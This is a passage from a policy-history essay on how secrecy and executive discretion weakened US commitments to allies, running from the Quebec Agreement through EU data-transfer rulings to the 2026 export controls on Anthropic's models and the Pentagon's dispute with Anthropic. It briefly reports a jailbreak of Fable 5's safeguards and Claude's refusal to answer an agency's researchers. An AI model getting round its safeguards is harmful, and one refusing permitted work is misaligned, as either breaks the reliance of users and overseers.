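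Congress had approved neither document. According to Hansard (1954), the official record of parliamentary debates, Churchill later said that the subject was too secret to reveal to Parliament, so ratification "did not arise here or in the United States". Clement Attlee, his wartime deputy, recalled that even the British War Cabinet had learned only that some agreement existed, and Churchill did not dispute this account.

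### Congress legislates without knowing

Attlee became prime minister in July 1945. That November he, Harry Truman and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, signed a statement calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a later State Department memorandum by Arneson, describes how quickly they disagreed about what it meant. Britain wanted American help with reactors for making plutonium, and Attlee argued that it had earned this help by giving up its own work during the war. Truman answered that the phrase covered only basic scientific information, and that nobody had told him it meant more.

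Secrecy also made the wartime promises hard to renew. The United Nations Charter requires members to register their international agreements for publication. American members of the Combined Policy Committee objected that any replacement for the Quebec Agreement would have to be registered and published while the United States was negotiating at the United Nations over international control of atomic energy. The committee gave up and referred the dispute back to the governments.

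Senator Brien McMahon had introduced a bill on atomic energy in December 1945, and the main dispute was whether civilians or soldiers should be in charge. In February 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and British police soon arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had worked on the joint project. Senators greatly tightened the bill's limits on information. The Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act, ended most atomic cooperation with other countries and made no exception for Britain. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent, the House approved it by 265 votes to 79, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

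Most members of Congress did not know of any promise to Britain, so they had no reason to use their veto to protect it. After August 1946, restoring the exchange required a new law, so the same veto made the breach harder to reverse.

On 8 January 1952 Churchill, prime minister again, showed McMahon the Quebec Agreement at the British embassy in Washington. According to Hansard, Churchill told the Commons in April 1954 that McMahon had said at once that there would have been no McMahon Act if he and his colleagues had seen it. McMahon was dead by then, and Churchill was using the remark to blame Attlee's government for losing Britain's rights. But McMahon had said publicly in 1952 that his committee had not been told the nature of the wartime agreements when it framed the law, and that Congress might rethink the matter. This confirms that he did not know what had been agreed, but he did not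 say that knowing would have stopped the Act.

Other evidence suggests that disclosure might not have saved the exchange. In May 1947 Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy about the agreements. Arthur Vandenberg, the Republican senator on whom Truman's policy in Europe depended, was appalled that they gave Britain a say over the use of American bombs. He and another Republican, Bourke Hickenlooper, pressed the administration to get rid of that provision.

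Members of Congress might have been more generous to Britain early in 1946, before the spy scandal and before they had a law to defend. But the evidence supports only a modest conclusion, because Truman knew about the Quebec Agreement and neither explained it to McMahon's committee nor vetoed the Atomic Energy Act.

Attlee told the Commons that the Truman administration had been fully prepared to keep its word until the Senate stopped it. Truman had already read the 1945 statement narrowly before the Act passed, which suggests he was less willing than Attlee believed. Secrecy made the breach easy but was probably not its only cause.

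Churchill thought Attlee should have confronted the Americans with the agreement before the Act passed. Attlee replied that he had no reason to suspect an American government had hidden it from its own legislators. His colleague Herbert Morrison asked whether Britain should have broken faith by publishing a secret document. Churchill himself, while out of office in 1951, had asked Truman to agree to publication but dropped the request when Truman appealed to him. A state that holds a secret promise from another cannot easily ask the other's legislature to defend it, since telling legislators may break the agreement.

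### Uranium, spies and a British bomb

Britain still had one thing the United States needed, uranium ore. Since July 1946 the two countries had split new supplies equally. Arneson reports that ore was piling up in Britain, far beyond its current needs, while the American programme was running short. In November 1947, after consulting the Joint Committee, the administration reopened negotiations.

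The resulting understanding, called the modus vivendi, replaced the Quebec Agreement on 7 January 1948. Britain gave up its say over the use of American bombs and let the United States take most of the ore. In return, the two countries would exchange information in nine agreed areas, as far as American law allowed. Arneson concedes that Washington was more restrictive than Britain wanted, and blames the 1946 Act. Talks on a fuller partnership collapsed after British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist from Britain's wartime team, in February 1950 for spying for the Soviet Union.

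Meanwhile, as a hedge, a small group of British ministers had decided in January 1947 to build a British bomb. Britain tested one off Western Australia on 3 October 1952, but this did not restore the old partnership. Before the Bermuda conference of December 1953, the British ambassador told the US State Department in confidence that Churchill still resented what he saw as America backing down. University of Toronto Libraries' *December 1953-January 1954* describes Churchill's plan to publish a history of the joint project to persuade Congress to loosen the Act. Congress amended the law in 1954 but still did not allow weapon designs to be shared.

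In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and in November Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb. In the summer of 1958 Congress changed the law again to let the executive share weapon designs, but only with allies that had already made substantial progress in developing nuclear weapons. The United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July, and it took effect on 4 August, after Congress had a chance to reject it.

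Sputnik made Washington want its allies' help more than before. Other allies faced the same Soviet threat, but only Britain received the designs. Britain already had its own weapons, so sharing with it gave away less and brought useful British work in return. If Britain had trusted the Hyde Park memorandum and built no weapons, it would not have qualified.

### Snowden and the end of Safe Harbor

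European law forbids companies from sending personal data to a country that does not protect it adequately. In 2000 the European Commission, the EU's executive, accepted an arrangement called Safe Harbor, in which American companies promised to follow certain privacy rules. National security needs could override those rules.

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large collection of the agency's secret documents. Some described Prism, a programme through which the NSA obtained messages and files from companies including Google, Facebook and Microsoft. Its legal basis was section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008. The section allows the agency to target foreigners abroad without individual warrants.

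The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978, oversees this surveillance. Its eleven judges all come from the ordinary federal courts and usually hear only the government's side, in secret. Under section 702 they review the government's general procedures each year but do not approve each foreign target. In 2013 a single order covered an estimated 89,138 targets. The procedures exist mainly to protect Americans whose messages the agency collects incidentally.

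Congress had known far more about this programme than about the Quebec Agreement. It passed section 702 after a public debate, and its intelligence committees received secret reports. But the people under surveillance were foreigners, and most legislators were content to protect only Americans.

Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish data regulator, because Facebook ran its European business from Dublin. He argued that Snowden's documents showed his data was unsafe in the United States. The regulator refused to investigate, since the Commission had already accepted Safe Harbor. In October 2015 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, struck down Safe Harbor.

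The judges held that a foreign country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to Europe's, though not necessarily identical. A law that gave the authorities general access to the content of people's communications violated the essence of the right to privacy, and one that left people without any legal remedy violated the essence of their right to a court. The Commission also had to check regularly that its approval was still justified. American law itself had to guarantee the protection, so assurances that American officials would behave well were not enough.

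### An ombudsperson without independence

The next arrangement, Privacy Shield, took effect in 2016. It relied on a directive in which Barack Obama told the intelligence agencies to respect foreigners' privacy, and on an ombudsperson in the State Department who would look into complaints. The Court of Justice struck it down in July 2020, in a second case that began with a complaint by Schrems.

The court found that American law did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary. Obama's directive bound the agencies but gave Europeans no rights they could enforce in court. The ombudsperson reported to the secretary of state, had no particular protection against dismissal and could not give the agencies binding orders. Mondaq's *EU-US Data Transfers Under Threat?* concludes from the two rulings that any approval requires oversight bodies to be effectively independent.

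American lawyers objected to a double standard. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the court was holding the NSA to rules that it could apply only partly to French or German spies. The objection has some merit, although the court was deciding only whether companies could send data out of Europe, which is clearly within its powers. The court objected that this directive gave nobody an enforceable right, but it did not rule out every executive order, so Washington could try again without Congress.

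### A review court made by executive order

Joe Biden tried again in October 2022 with an executive order that limits surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate for listed purposes and gives Europeans a way to complain. A complaint goes through the person's national regulator to an official in the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies. Either side can then ask for a ruling from the Data Protection Review Court, which the attorney general set up by regulation inside the Justice Department. Its judges come from outside the government, the attorney general may dismiss them only for cause, and their decisions bind the agencies.

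The order also removes the obstacle that defeated the plaintiffs in *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, since a European who complains does not have to show that the government intercepted his messages. But he never finds out whether it did, because every complainant is told the same thing, that either the review found no violation or the court ordered a remedy.

European pressure had won a remedy that Congress had not offered, but a president can withdraw it by rescinding the executive order. He can also add new purposes for surveillance and keep them secret if he decides that publishing them would endanger national security. Scott (2026) reported in *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying* that Donald Trump had not rescinded the order by May 2026, and that only two complaints had reached the review court. Scott also wrote that the president can remove the court's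 judges, even though the regulation limits the attorney general's power to do so. Schrems has said that it takes "a lot of mental flexibility" to accept such a body as an independent court.

The Commission accepted the new system, the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. Its decision gave supporting roles to two other American bodies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would punish companies that broke their privacy promises, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board would review the handling of complaints every year. The board has five members from both parties and access to secret files. Its reviews were among the few ways an outsider could tell whether the system worked, because the standard answer to a complaint tells the complainant nothing.

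### Overseers whom the president can dismiss

Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members in January 2025, which left it without a quorum and, according to *Third Time's the Charm?* (Satish, 2026), disrupted its annual review. Two of the three sued. A district judge ruled in May 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful, but the appeals court suspended his ruling. In November 2026, James (2026) was still urging the courts to protect the board in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. Trump left Biden's order unchanged but removed the people who were supposed to tell Europeans whether the government was following it.

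The Supreme Court then weakened the other body, the FTC. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, on 29 June 2026, it held that the president may dismiss the agency's members without giving a reason, and overruled a precedent from 1935. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions For EU-US Data Transfers* points out that the European Commission's decision had described the FTC as independent and had cited the legal limits on dismissal. Congress had set those limits by statute, the form of protection that European critics wanted for the rest of the system.

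The ruling makes it harder to guarantee an independent overseer inside the executive branch. It does not settle the oversight board's case, because the board investigates and advises but does not enforce the law. Congress could give foreigners' complaints to the surveillance court, whose judges hold office for life, but a complainant there might again have to prove that the government had intercepted his messages.

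*EDPB Calls for Review of EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (Hunton) reports that Europe's data regulators asked the Commission in July 2026 to examine the ruling. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that officials on both sides defended the framework that November. The American official in charge said the FTC could still enforce companies' promises. His European counterpart said the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework and had little to do with government access to data. She was right about the FTC, but the dismissals from the oversight board directly affect government access.

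### Latombe's challenge

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament who sits on the board of France's data regulator, sued in his own name to annul the 2023 decision. He argued that the review court was not independent and that American agencies collected data in bulk without prior permission. The EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, dismissed his case on 3 September 2025.

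The General Court examined the substance of the review court's safeguards and did not consider its creation by the executive disqualifying. It accepted that judges could review bulk collection afterwards instead of approving it beforehand. It judged the Commission's decision by the law and facts of July 2023, before Trump returned to office. If American law changed later, the Commission had to respond, and could suspend or repeal its approval. BCLP's *The EU-US Data Privacy Framework survives an annulment challenge* reports that the court found the safeguards sufficient "at this time".

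On this approach, a safeguard that a president can revoke is acceptable as long as Europeans monitor it and can withdraw their consent. The weakness is that the Commission is the monitor, and it has defended all three arrangements. Lawyers writing for Mondaq think the Commission is unlikely to repeal its own decision whatever happens in Washington. It also has less information to work with when the American board that should report on the system cannot function.

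Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025), the notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, lists the United States as a party, so Washington can argue for its interests before European judges. By contrast, Germany did not get a hearing at the American Supreme Court when it tried to stop Walter LaGrand's execution. The Court of Justice had not ruled by November 2026, and Mondaq's lawyers expected a judgment in the first half of 2027. Schrems was preparing another challenge based on the *Slaughter* ruling.

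### Why Europe had more leverage than Britain

| Arrangement | Who knew | Who could reverse it | How long it lasted | What won a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec and Hyde Park, 1943–44 | A few officials in each country | A president, or Congress by ordinary law | About three years in practice | Uranium ore in 1948, British weapons and Sputnik in 1958 |
| Mutual Defence Agreement, 1958 | Congress and the public, apart from technical details | A president or Congress | Still in force in 2026 | – |
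| Safe Harbor, 2000 | The public knew the rules but not the scale of surveillance | The Commission or the Court of Justice; American agencies could weaken it unseen | Fifteen years | The threat to stop data transfers |
| Privacy Shield, 2016 | The public knew the rules | A president, the Commission or the Court of Justice | Four years | The threat to stop data transfers |
| Data Privacy Framework, 2023 | The public knew the rules but not the results of complaints | A president, the Commission or the Court of Justice | Still in force in November 2026 | – |

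The durations of these arrangements are hard to compare because Congress ended the exchange with Britain, while European judges ended Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield. Safe Harbor lasted fifteen years mostly because Europeans did not know what American agencies were doing.

Britain contributed its research and its scientists' time at the start and could not take them back, whereas Europe transfers data every day and can stop. In the earlier model, a partner that stood to lose 30 could tolerate a 0.2 risk of betrayal. If the partner instead delivers its side in ten equal instalments and stops as soon as it discovers a breach, discovery after two instalments limits its loss to 6 and raises the tolerable risk to 0.5. If secrecy delays discovery until the fifth instalment, it loses 15 and the tolerable risk falls to 0.32. Uranium was the part of Britain's contribution that worked this way, and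 it brought the Americans back to negotiations in 1947.

Europe also had a court, in Luxembourg, that its own negotiators could not overrule. The Commission accepted each American offer, and without the court it might well have tolerated Safe Harbor for longer. After 2015 it could truthfully tell Washington that the court would strike down a weak offer. Schelling described the same advantage for American negotiators constrained by Congress. In this case, the weaker partner's institutions did more to secure American restraint than America's own did.

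Two cases cannot show how often secrecy undoes American promises. Both are famous because something went wrong and became public, so comparing them leaves out secret promises that the United States kept and breaches that nobody has discovered. The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one difference, since Britain was a wartime ally seeking weapons and the EU is a large market protecting its citizens' privacy. The history of the 1958 agreement also cannot prove that Congress's consent made it last, because the United States has had good reasons of its own to keep it.

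If Europe used its leverage and stopped the transfers, it would hurt its own companies as well as American ones. Scott quotes an American official who put the transatlantic economic relationship at $9.8 trillion and said that much of it depends on moving data. More than 3,700 organisations were using the framework in November 2026. The Commission has to weigh the economic harm each time it reviews the American safeguards, but the judges in Luxembourg have twice declined to let that harm decide the matter.

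## The 2026 restrictions on frontier AI

Europe had leverage over Washington because it could stop sending data. It has no comparable leverage over the strongest AI models, often called frontier models. American companies run these models on computers they control, and foreigners use them over the internet, so a foreign user can lose access overnight. In June 2026 a letter from the US Commerce Department had this effect worldwide.

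No treaty or statute guaranteed allies access to these models, so the letter broke no formal commitment. But allied governments and companies had come to rely on them, partly for defence against hackers. If legislators, judges, reporters and voters restrain a leading state, one department should find it hard to withdraw such a service without warning.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic, the AI company already in dispute with the Pentagon, had held its Mythos model back from wide release because of its hacking ability. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards meant to block its use for hacking. The American and British governments had tested the safeguards beforehand, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the administration had approved the launch.

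Two days later, according to ChinaTalk, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called someone in the administration about "jailbreaks", ways of getting round the model's safeguards. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreigner, anywhere in the world, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, in The Straits Times, reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

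The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

| Date | Day | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | 0 | Anthropic receives the letter and switches off both models |
| 14 June | 2 | More than 80 security executives and experts ask the government to lift the controls |
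| 15 June | 3 | Reuters sees a copy of the letter; Anthropic's engineers meet officials at the Commerce Department |
| 16 June | 4 | Bloomberg publishes the letter |
| 18 June | 6 | A congressman's office sends Lutnick questions |
| 23 June | 11 | An American customer of Anthropic sues |
| 26 June | 14 | Lutnick exempts selected organisations from the controls on Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | 18 | Lutnick lifts the controls on both models; Fable 5 returns the next day |

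Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes the letter of 26 June, in which Lutnick wrote that the safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. These partners were American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use the model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss of Mythos had also weakened the cyber defences of allies around the world, but the exemption did not cover those allies.

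Four days later, Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models in a letter that Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes. DW reported that Anthropic had made several commitments in return, including to actively look for and address security problems. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick said publicly that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

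### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter gave one reason, the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI, said that a company that both Anthropic and the government trusted had shown how to defeat Fable's safeguards. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He said that the jailbreak had made a cyber weapon usable, and that the export control was a last resort.

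Anthropic disputed almost all of this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, this had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It conceded that nobody can yet make a model immune to every jailbreak. Both accounts come from interested parties, and outsiders could not check them because the government had not published its evidence.

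Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a third explanation, based on a single source, that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic said the government never raised this. Hoefer thinks the dispute depends on which test the government was applying. Anthropic's comparison with other models is a good defence if a model is dangerous only when it lets an adversary do something new, but it is irrelevant if having a dangerous ability is enough.

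A serious argument for the second test is that a government can lift a restriction that turns out to be needless, but it cannot take back an ability that has spread. Officials who had just heard of a possible breach therefore had some reason to stop access first and investigate afterwards. But, as Hoefer notes, nearly every frontier model has some ability that officials could call sensitive, so this test would let them control almost any model.

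The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had blacklisted Anthropic that winter, welcomed the order as proof that he had been right. Critics therefore suspected that the administration was punishing the company. CEPA, a think tank, stressed that the government had reviewed and cleared the model, then had it disabled within a day of a corporate complaint. The suspicion is reasonable but unproven, and the quick reversal of the order is some evidence against it.

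### Was access an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main law under which the Commerce Department controls exports of civilian technology that has military uses. To avoid the delay of public rule-making, the department can privately notify a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

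Lutnick cited two powers. The first lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The second lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

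The second power concerns a short list of countries, but the letter also applied to Canadians and Japanese. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing for Mondaq, accepted that the models' reported hacking ability gave the department factual grounds to worry about foreign intelligence services, but they found no precedent for using that worry to restrict every foreigner.

Lawyers also doubted that Anthropic had exported anything. Fable's users type questions and receive answers, but the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, stay on Anthropic's servers. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred.

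Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also compares access to a model with the release of ordinary software. The rules restrict releasing source code, which programmers can read, to foreigners. They exclude object code, which only machines run, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The department could answer that rivals can copy a model by training their own on a massive number of its answers, as Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. The essay argues that if the possibility of reconstructing source code does not make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of copying a model should not make access to it one.

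The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) made the best argument for the department in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calling its authority "facially plausible". The rules define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a hacking tool might be an export. This would support a ban on such answers, but it would support a ban on the whole model only if Anthropic's filters could not block them, which was in dispute.

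The House had also acted as though the department lacked the power. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate remote use of controlled technology. Legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency already has, so the bill doesn't prove the department lacked it. But in February the Supreme Court had refused to read a power to impose tariffs into a statute that never mentioned them, and a judge might have been similarly skeptical of Lutnick's reading.

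### Who could object

"Is informed" letters normally stay private, and the Commerce Department did not publish this one. The public learned of it because Anthropic announced it the same evening, and journalists then obtained copies. Like a tariff, the order could not stay hidden, because hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable and noticed when it disappeared. But the publicity came too late to warn foreign users, because the order took effect within hours on a Friday evening.

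On 2 June the White House announced a voluntary framework that asked companies to let the government examine powerful models before release and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the administration imposed a licence requirement on one company. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticised officials for passing over their own framework in favour of the "least answerable instrument" they had.

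The only lawsuit over the order came from Legion LegalTech, an American start-up that had built its litigation software on Fable and had employees in Canada. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion sued in federal court in Washington. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order went beyond what the export-control and emergency-powers statutes allow. Legion also argued that Fable's answers were "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from emergency sanctions.

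Legion dropped the case once access returned, so no judge ruled on whether the order was lawful. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of Legion's lawyers said that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat. A foreign customer would have had more trouble than Legion in bringing such a case. Foreigners' only prospect of a ruling came from Legion's American contract, just as it had come from American importers' bills in the tariff cases.

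Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated. A lawsuit could have taken months, and the company had just filed confidentially to go public. Its engineers met officials almost every day, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, joined the meeting on 15 June. The security experts who wrote to the government on Anthropic's behalf included executives at Nvidia and Adobe. Rozenshtein thought the administration also wanted a quick settlement, since a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry.

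Foreign governments could raise the matter with American officials, and both Lutnick and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were due at the G7 summit in France that week. When Lutnick relented, he cited the company's commitments, and there is little public evidence that allied objections moved him. The Spectator Australia's *America's Anthropic blackout won't make the world safer* (2026) criticized the order for treating a researcher in London or a company in Berlin as no less dangerous than users in China or Iran.

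### Correction or discretion

On a favourable reading, the system corrected itself. The press published a secret order within days, experts and customers objected, the government negotiated, and everyone had the public model back in less than three weeks, whereas the emergency tariffs had lasted more than a year. In *The Anthropic episode*, the legal scholar Christakis argued that the order may have responded to a real security concern and that, even if it was disproportionate, Europeans should not see it as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. Americans also lost access to the models, which supports his view.

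On the other reading, foreigners regained access to the models because one department reversed its decision. Rasser (2026) wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has no trusted process for judging the risks of frontier models, so officials fall back on emergency controls and private pressure. The importers who challenged the tariffs won a judgment that constrains later presidents, whereas Anthropic's customers got a letter, four days after Lutnick had reserved the right to change the controls if circumstances changed, as the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports.

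The second reading fits the record better. Of the four checks, only a court might have had the power to end the order by itself, and no court reached the question. The first reading is right that the order hurt the United States, and officials may hesitate next time if they expect similar harm. But that protection depends on how many Americans a cut-off would hurt. An order that shut out only foreigners would do much less harm at home, and such an order will be possible if companies learn to verify their users' nationality.

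Most foreign customers went back to Fable, but their return is weak evidence that they trusted Washington. The partner in the earlier example could tolerate only a 0.2 risk of betrayal because it stood to lose 30. If it loses only 1 from an eighteen-day cut-off, the tolerable risk rises to 8/11, or about 0.73. Such a partner will keep using a service it expects to lose from time to time, as long as it can manage during the interruptions.

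### Requests in place of orders

On the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. OpenAI received no order like the one sent to Anthropic, but it had shown the government what the models could do, and officials had asked it to start with organisations whose names it shared with them. OpenAI described this as a short-term step towards wider release in the coming weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later models.

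By mid-July the practice had spread. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, relays a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of organisations allowed to use their strongest cyber models. The companies had previously chosen these organisations themselves. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources said it was not.

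A government request is harder to challenge than an order. Legion could point to a letter and ask a judge to compare it with the statute, but when a company agrees to a request, there may be no legal act for a court to review, no notice for a reporter to obtain and nothing the government has to justify. Foreign customers cannot easily tell whether the company or the government turned them down.

Requests of this kind may still be better for allies than the June letter, which removed a model that people were already using. The requests delay access to new models, which allies have not yet built anything on. A government that has just learned what a new model can do also has a sensible reason to let defenders use it before attackers can.

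European governments were nevertheless frustrated. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, reports that EU institutions had openly demanded access to Mythos and that only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate it at first. American agencies, including the National Security Agency, were testing it for both cyber defence and digital espionage. NATO met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the controls ended, but the official agenda was expected to barely cover the subject, leaving allies to press Washington only in informal talks.

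In September, according to a Politico report described by Mint, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. The institute, a government body set up in 2023, tests new models before their release. A senior official said Washington wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. He said that the companies were American and that the policy had applied to every new frontier model.

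Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of American organisations. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so Britain had not lost all access. But the companies had always provided access voluntarily, and Britain had no agreement that it could ask Congress or a court to uphold. Ending Britain's access to atomic research in 1946 had taken an act of Congress, whereas a request from a White House office was enough to hold back a model in 2026.

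The American reason for testing first is partly persuasive. If a model can find unknown flaws in software, every additional user is another possible leak, and officials want to repair their own systems before a leak happens. But allies run much of the same software, so they stay exposed while the Americans have a head start. They also have to trust that American agencies are not using that time to look for weaknesses in allied systems.

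The British public learned about the missing model partly from a letter to a parliamentary committee, in which the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap. In its public reply, the British government avoided complaining and said that no country could tackle such risks alone.

### What Congress wanted

Congress could have changed the law at any point in 2026 to limit the department's discretion, but the president could have vetoed the change, and few members seem to have been thinking about allies. In a June letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), the office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, wrote that the department appeared to be using export controls in a significant new way, which raised important questions for the American AI industry.

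In July, members of the House introduced a bill in response to a hack by an OpenAI model. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reports that it would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models. Anthropic had asked in June for the government to have such a power, provided that it came with a fair and transparent process grounded in technical facts. A statute of that kind would give foreign users published standards. It would also settle, in the government's favour, the question that Legion's lawsuit raised.

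The Democrats won both houses in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and take control in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes many promised investigations, including some into AI companies and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. More than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a bill on frontier models to expand safety incident reporting and require audits where AI systems help build new AI systems.

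Late in the year, lawmakers focused mostly on chip sales to China, after reports linked Nvidia's chief executive to a suspected Chinese agent. They wanted to add new restrictions to the annual defence act. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, one bill would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules and could make it harder for later administrations to loosen them. Another would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their own sales of chip-making equipment. The Remote Access Security Act had not yet become law in early December.

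Congress wants stricter controls on technology than the president does, at least where China is concerned. A congressional veto over the loosening of controls would protect Americans against a president who allows too many sales. It would not stop a president from cutting off an ally, and if Congress extended the veto to AI models, it could make a cutoff harder to reverse. None of the main bills would guarantee allies access to any technology.

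Congress has shown that it can expose the department's decisions when enough members care. In November, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records showing that officials had approved nearly 880,000 American chips for Chinese buyers by May. That disclosure took six months and came only after a scandal. No comparable disclosure about the June letter has followed.

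### A company that went to court

Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's blacklisting, and the results show what a well-funded American company can achieve in court. In July 2025 it had won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon later insisted on using the company's Claude models for all lawful purposes, without the exceptions Anthropic wanted for surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, after talks failed, Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March.

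The Pentagon invoked two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts. Judge Rita Lin upheld the first challenge in August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) notes that the government had banned defence contractors from all business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, and calls the record offered to justify this "slim". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that Lin found the designation broke the statute and was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements.

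The second case, which concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, went to the federal appeals court in Washington. The court ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judges Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, and Neomi Rao formed the majority, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

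The rulings differ partly because they applied different statutes. Lin read hers as requiring the company to have a bad motive, which Anthropic did not. The appeals court did not dispute this but held that the 2018 act has no such requirement, so a product can be a risk even if its maker means no harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the court asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and resolved legal ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

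The majority found enough evidence in Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and in Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon argued that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, which is a fair concern for any army that depends on a supplier. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery, but the court thought it was enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

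Seventeen former national security officials who had served under presidents of both parties asked the full appeals court to reconsider. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their main point, that Hegseth announced the designation four days before he completed the review the law requires. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, warns that the ruling widens the range of conduct that counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. The panel had delayed the effect of its decision. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the administration urged the full court on 18 November not to rehear the case.

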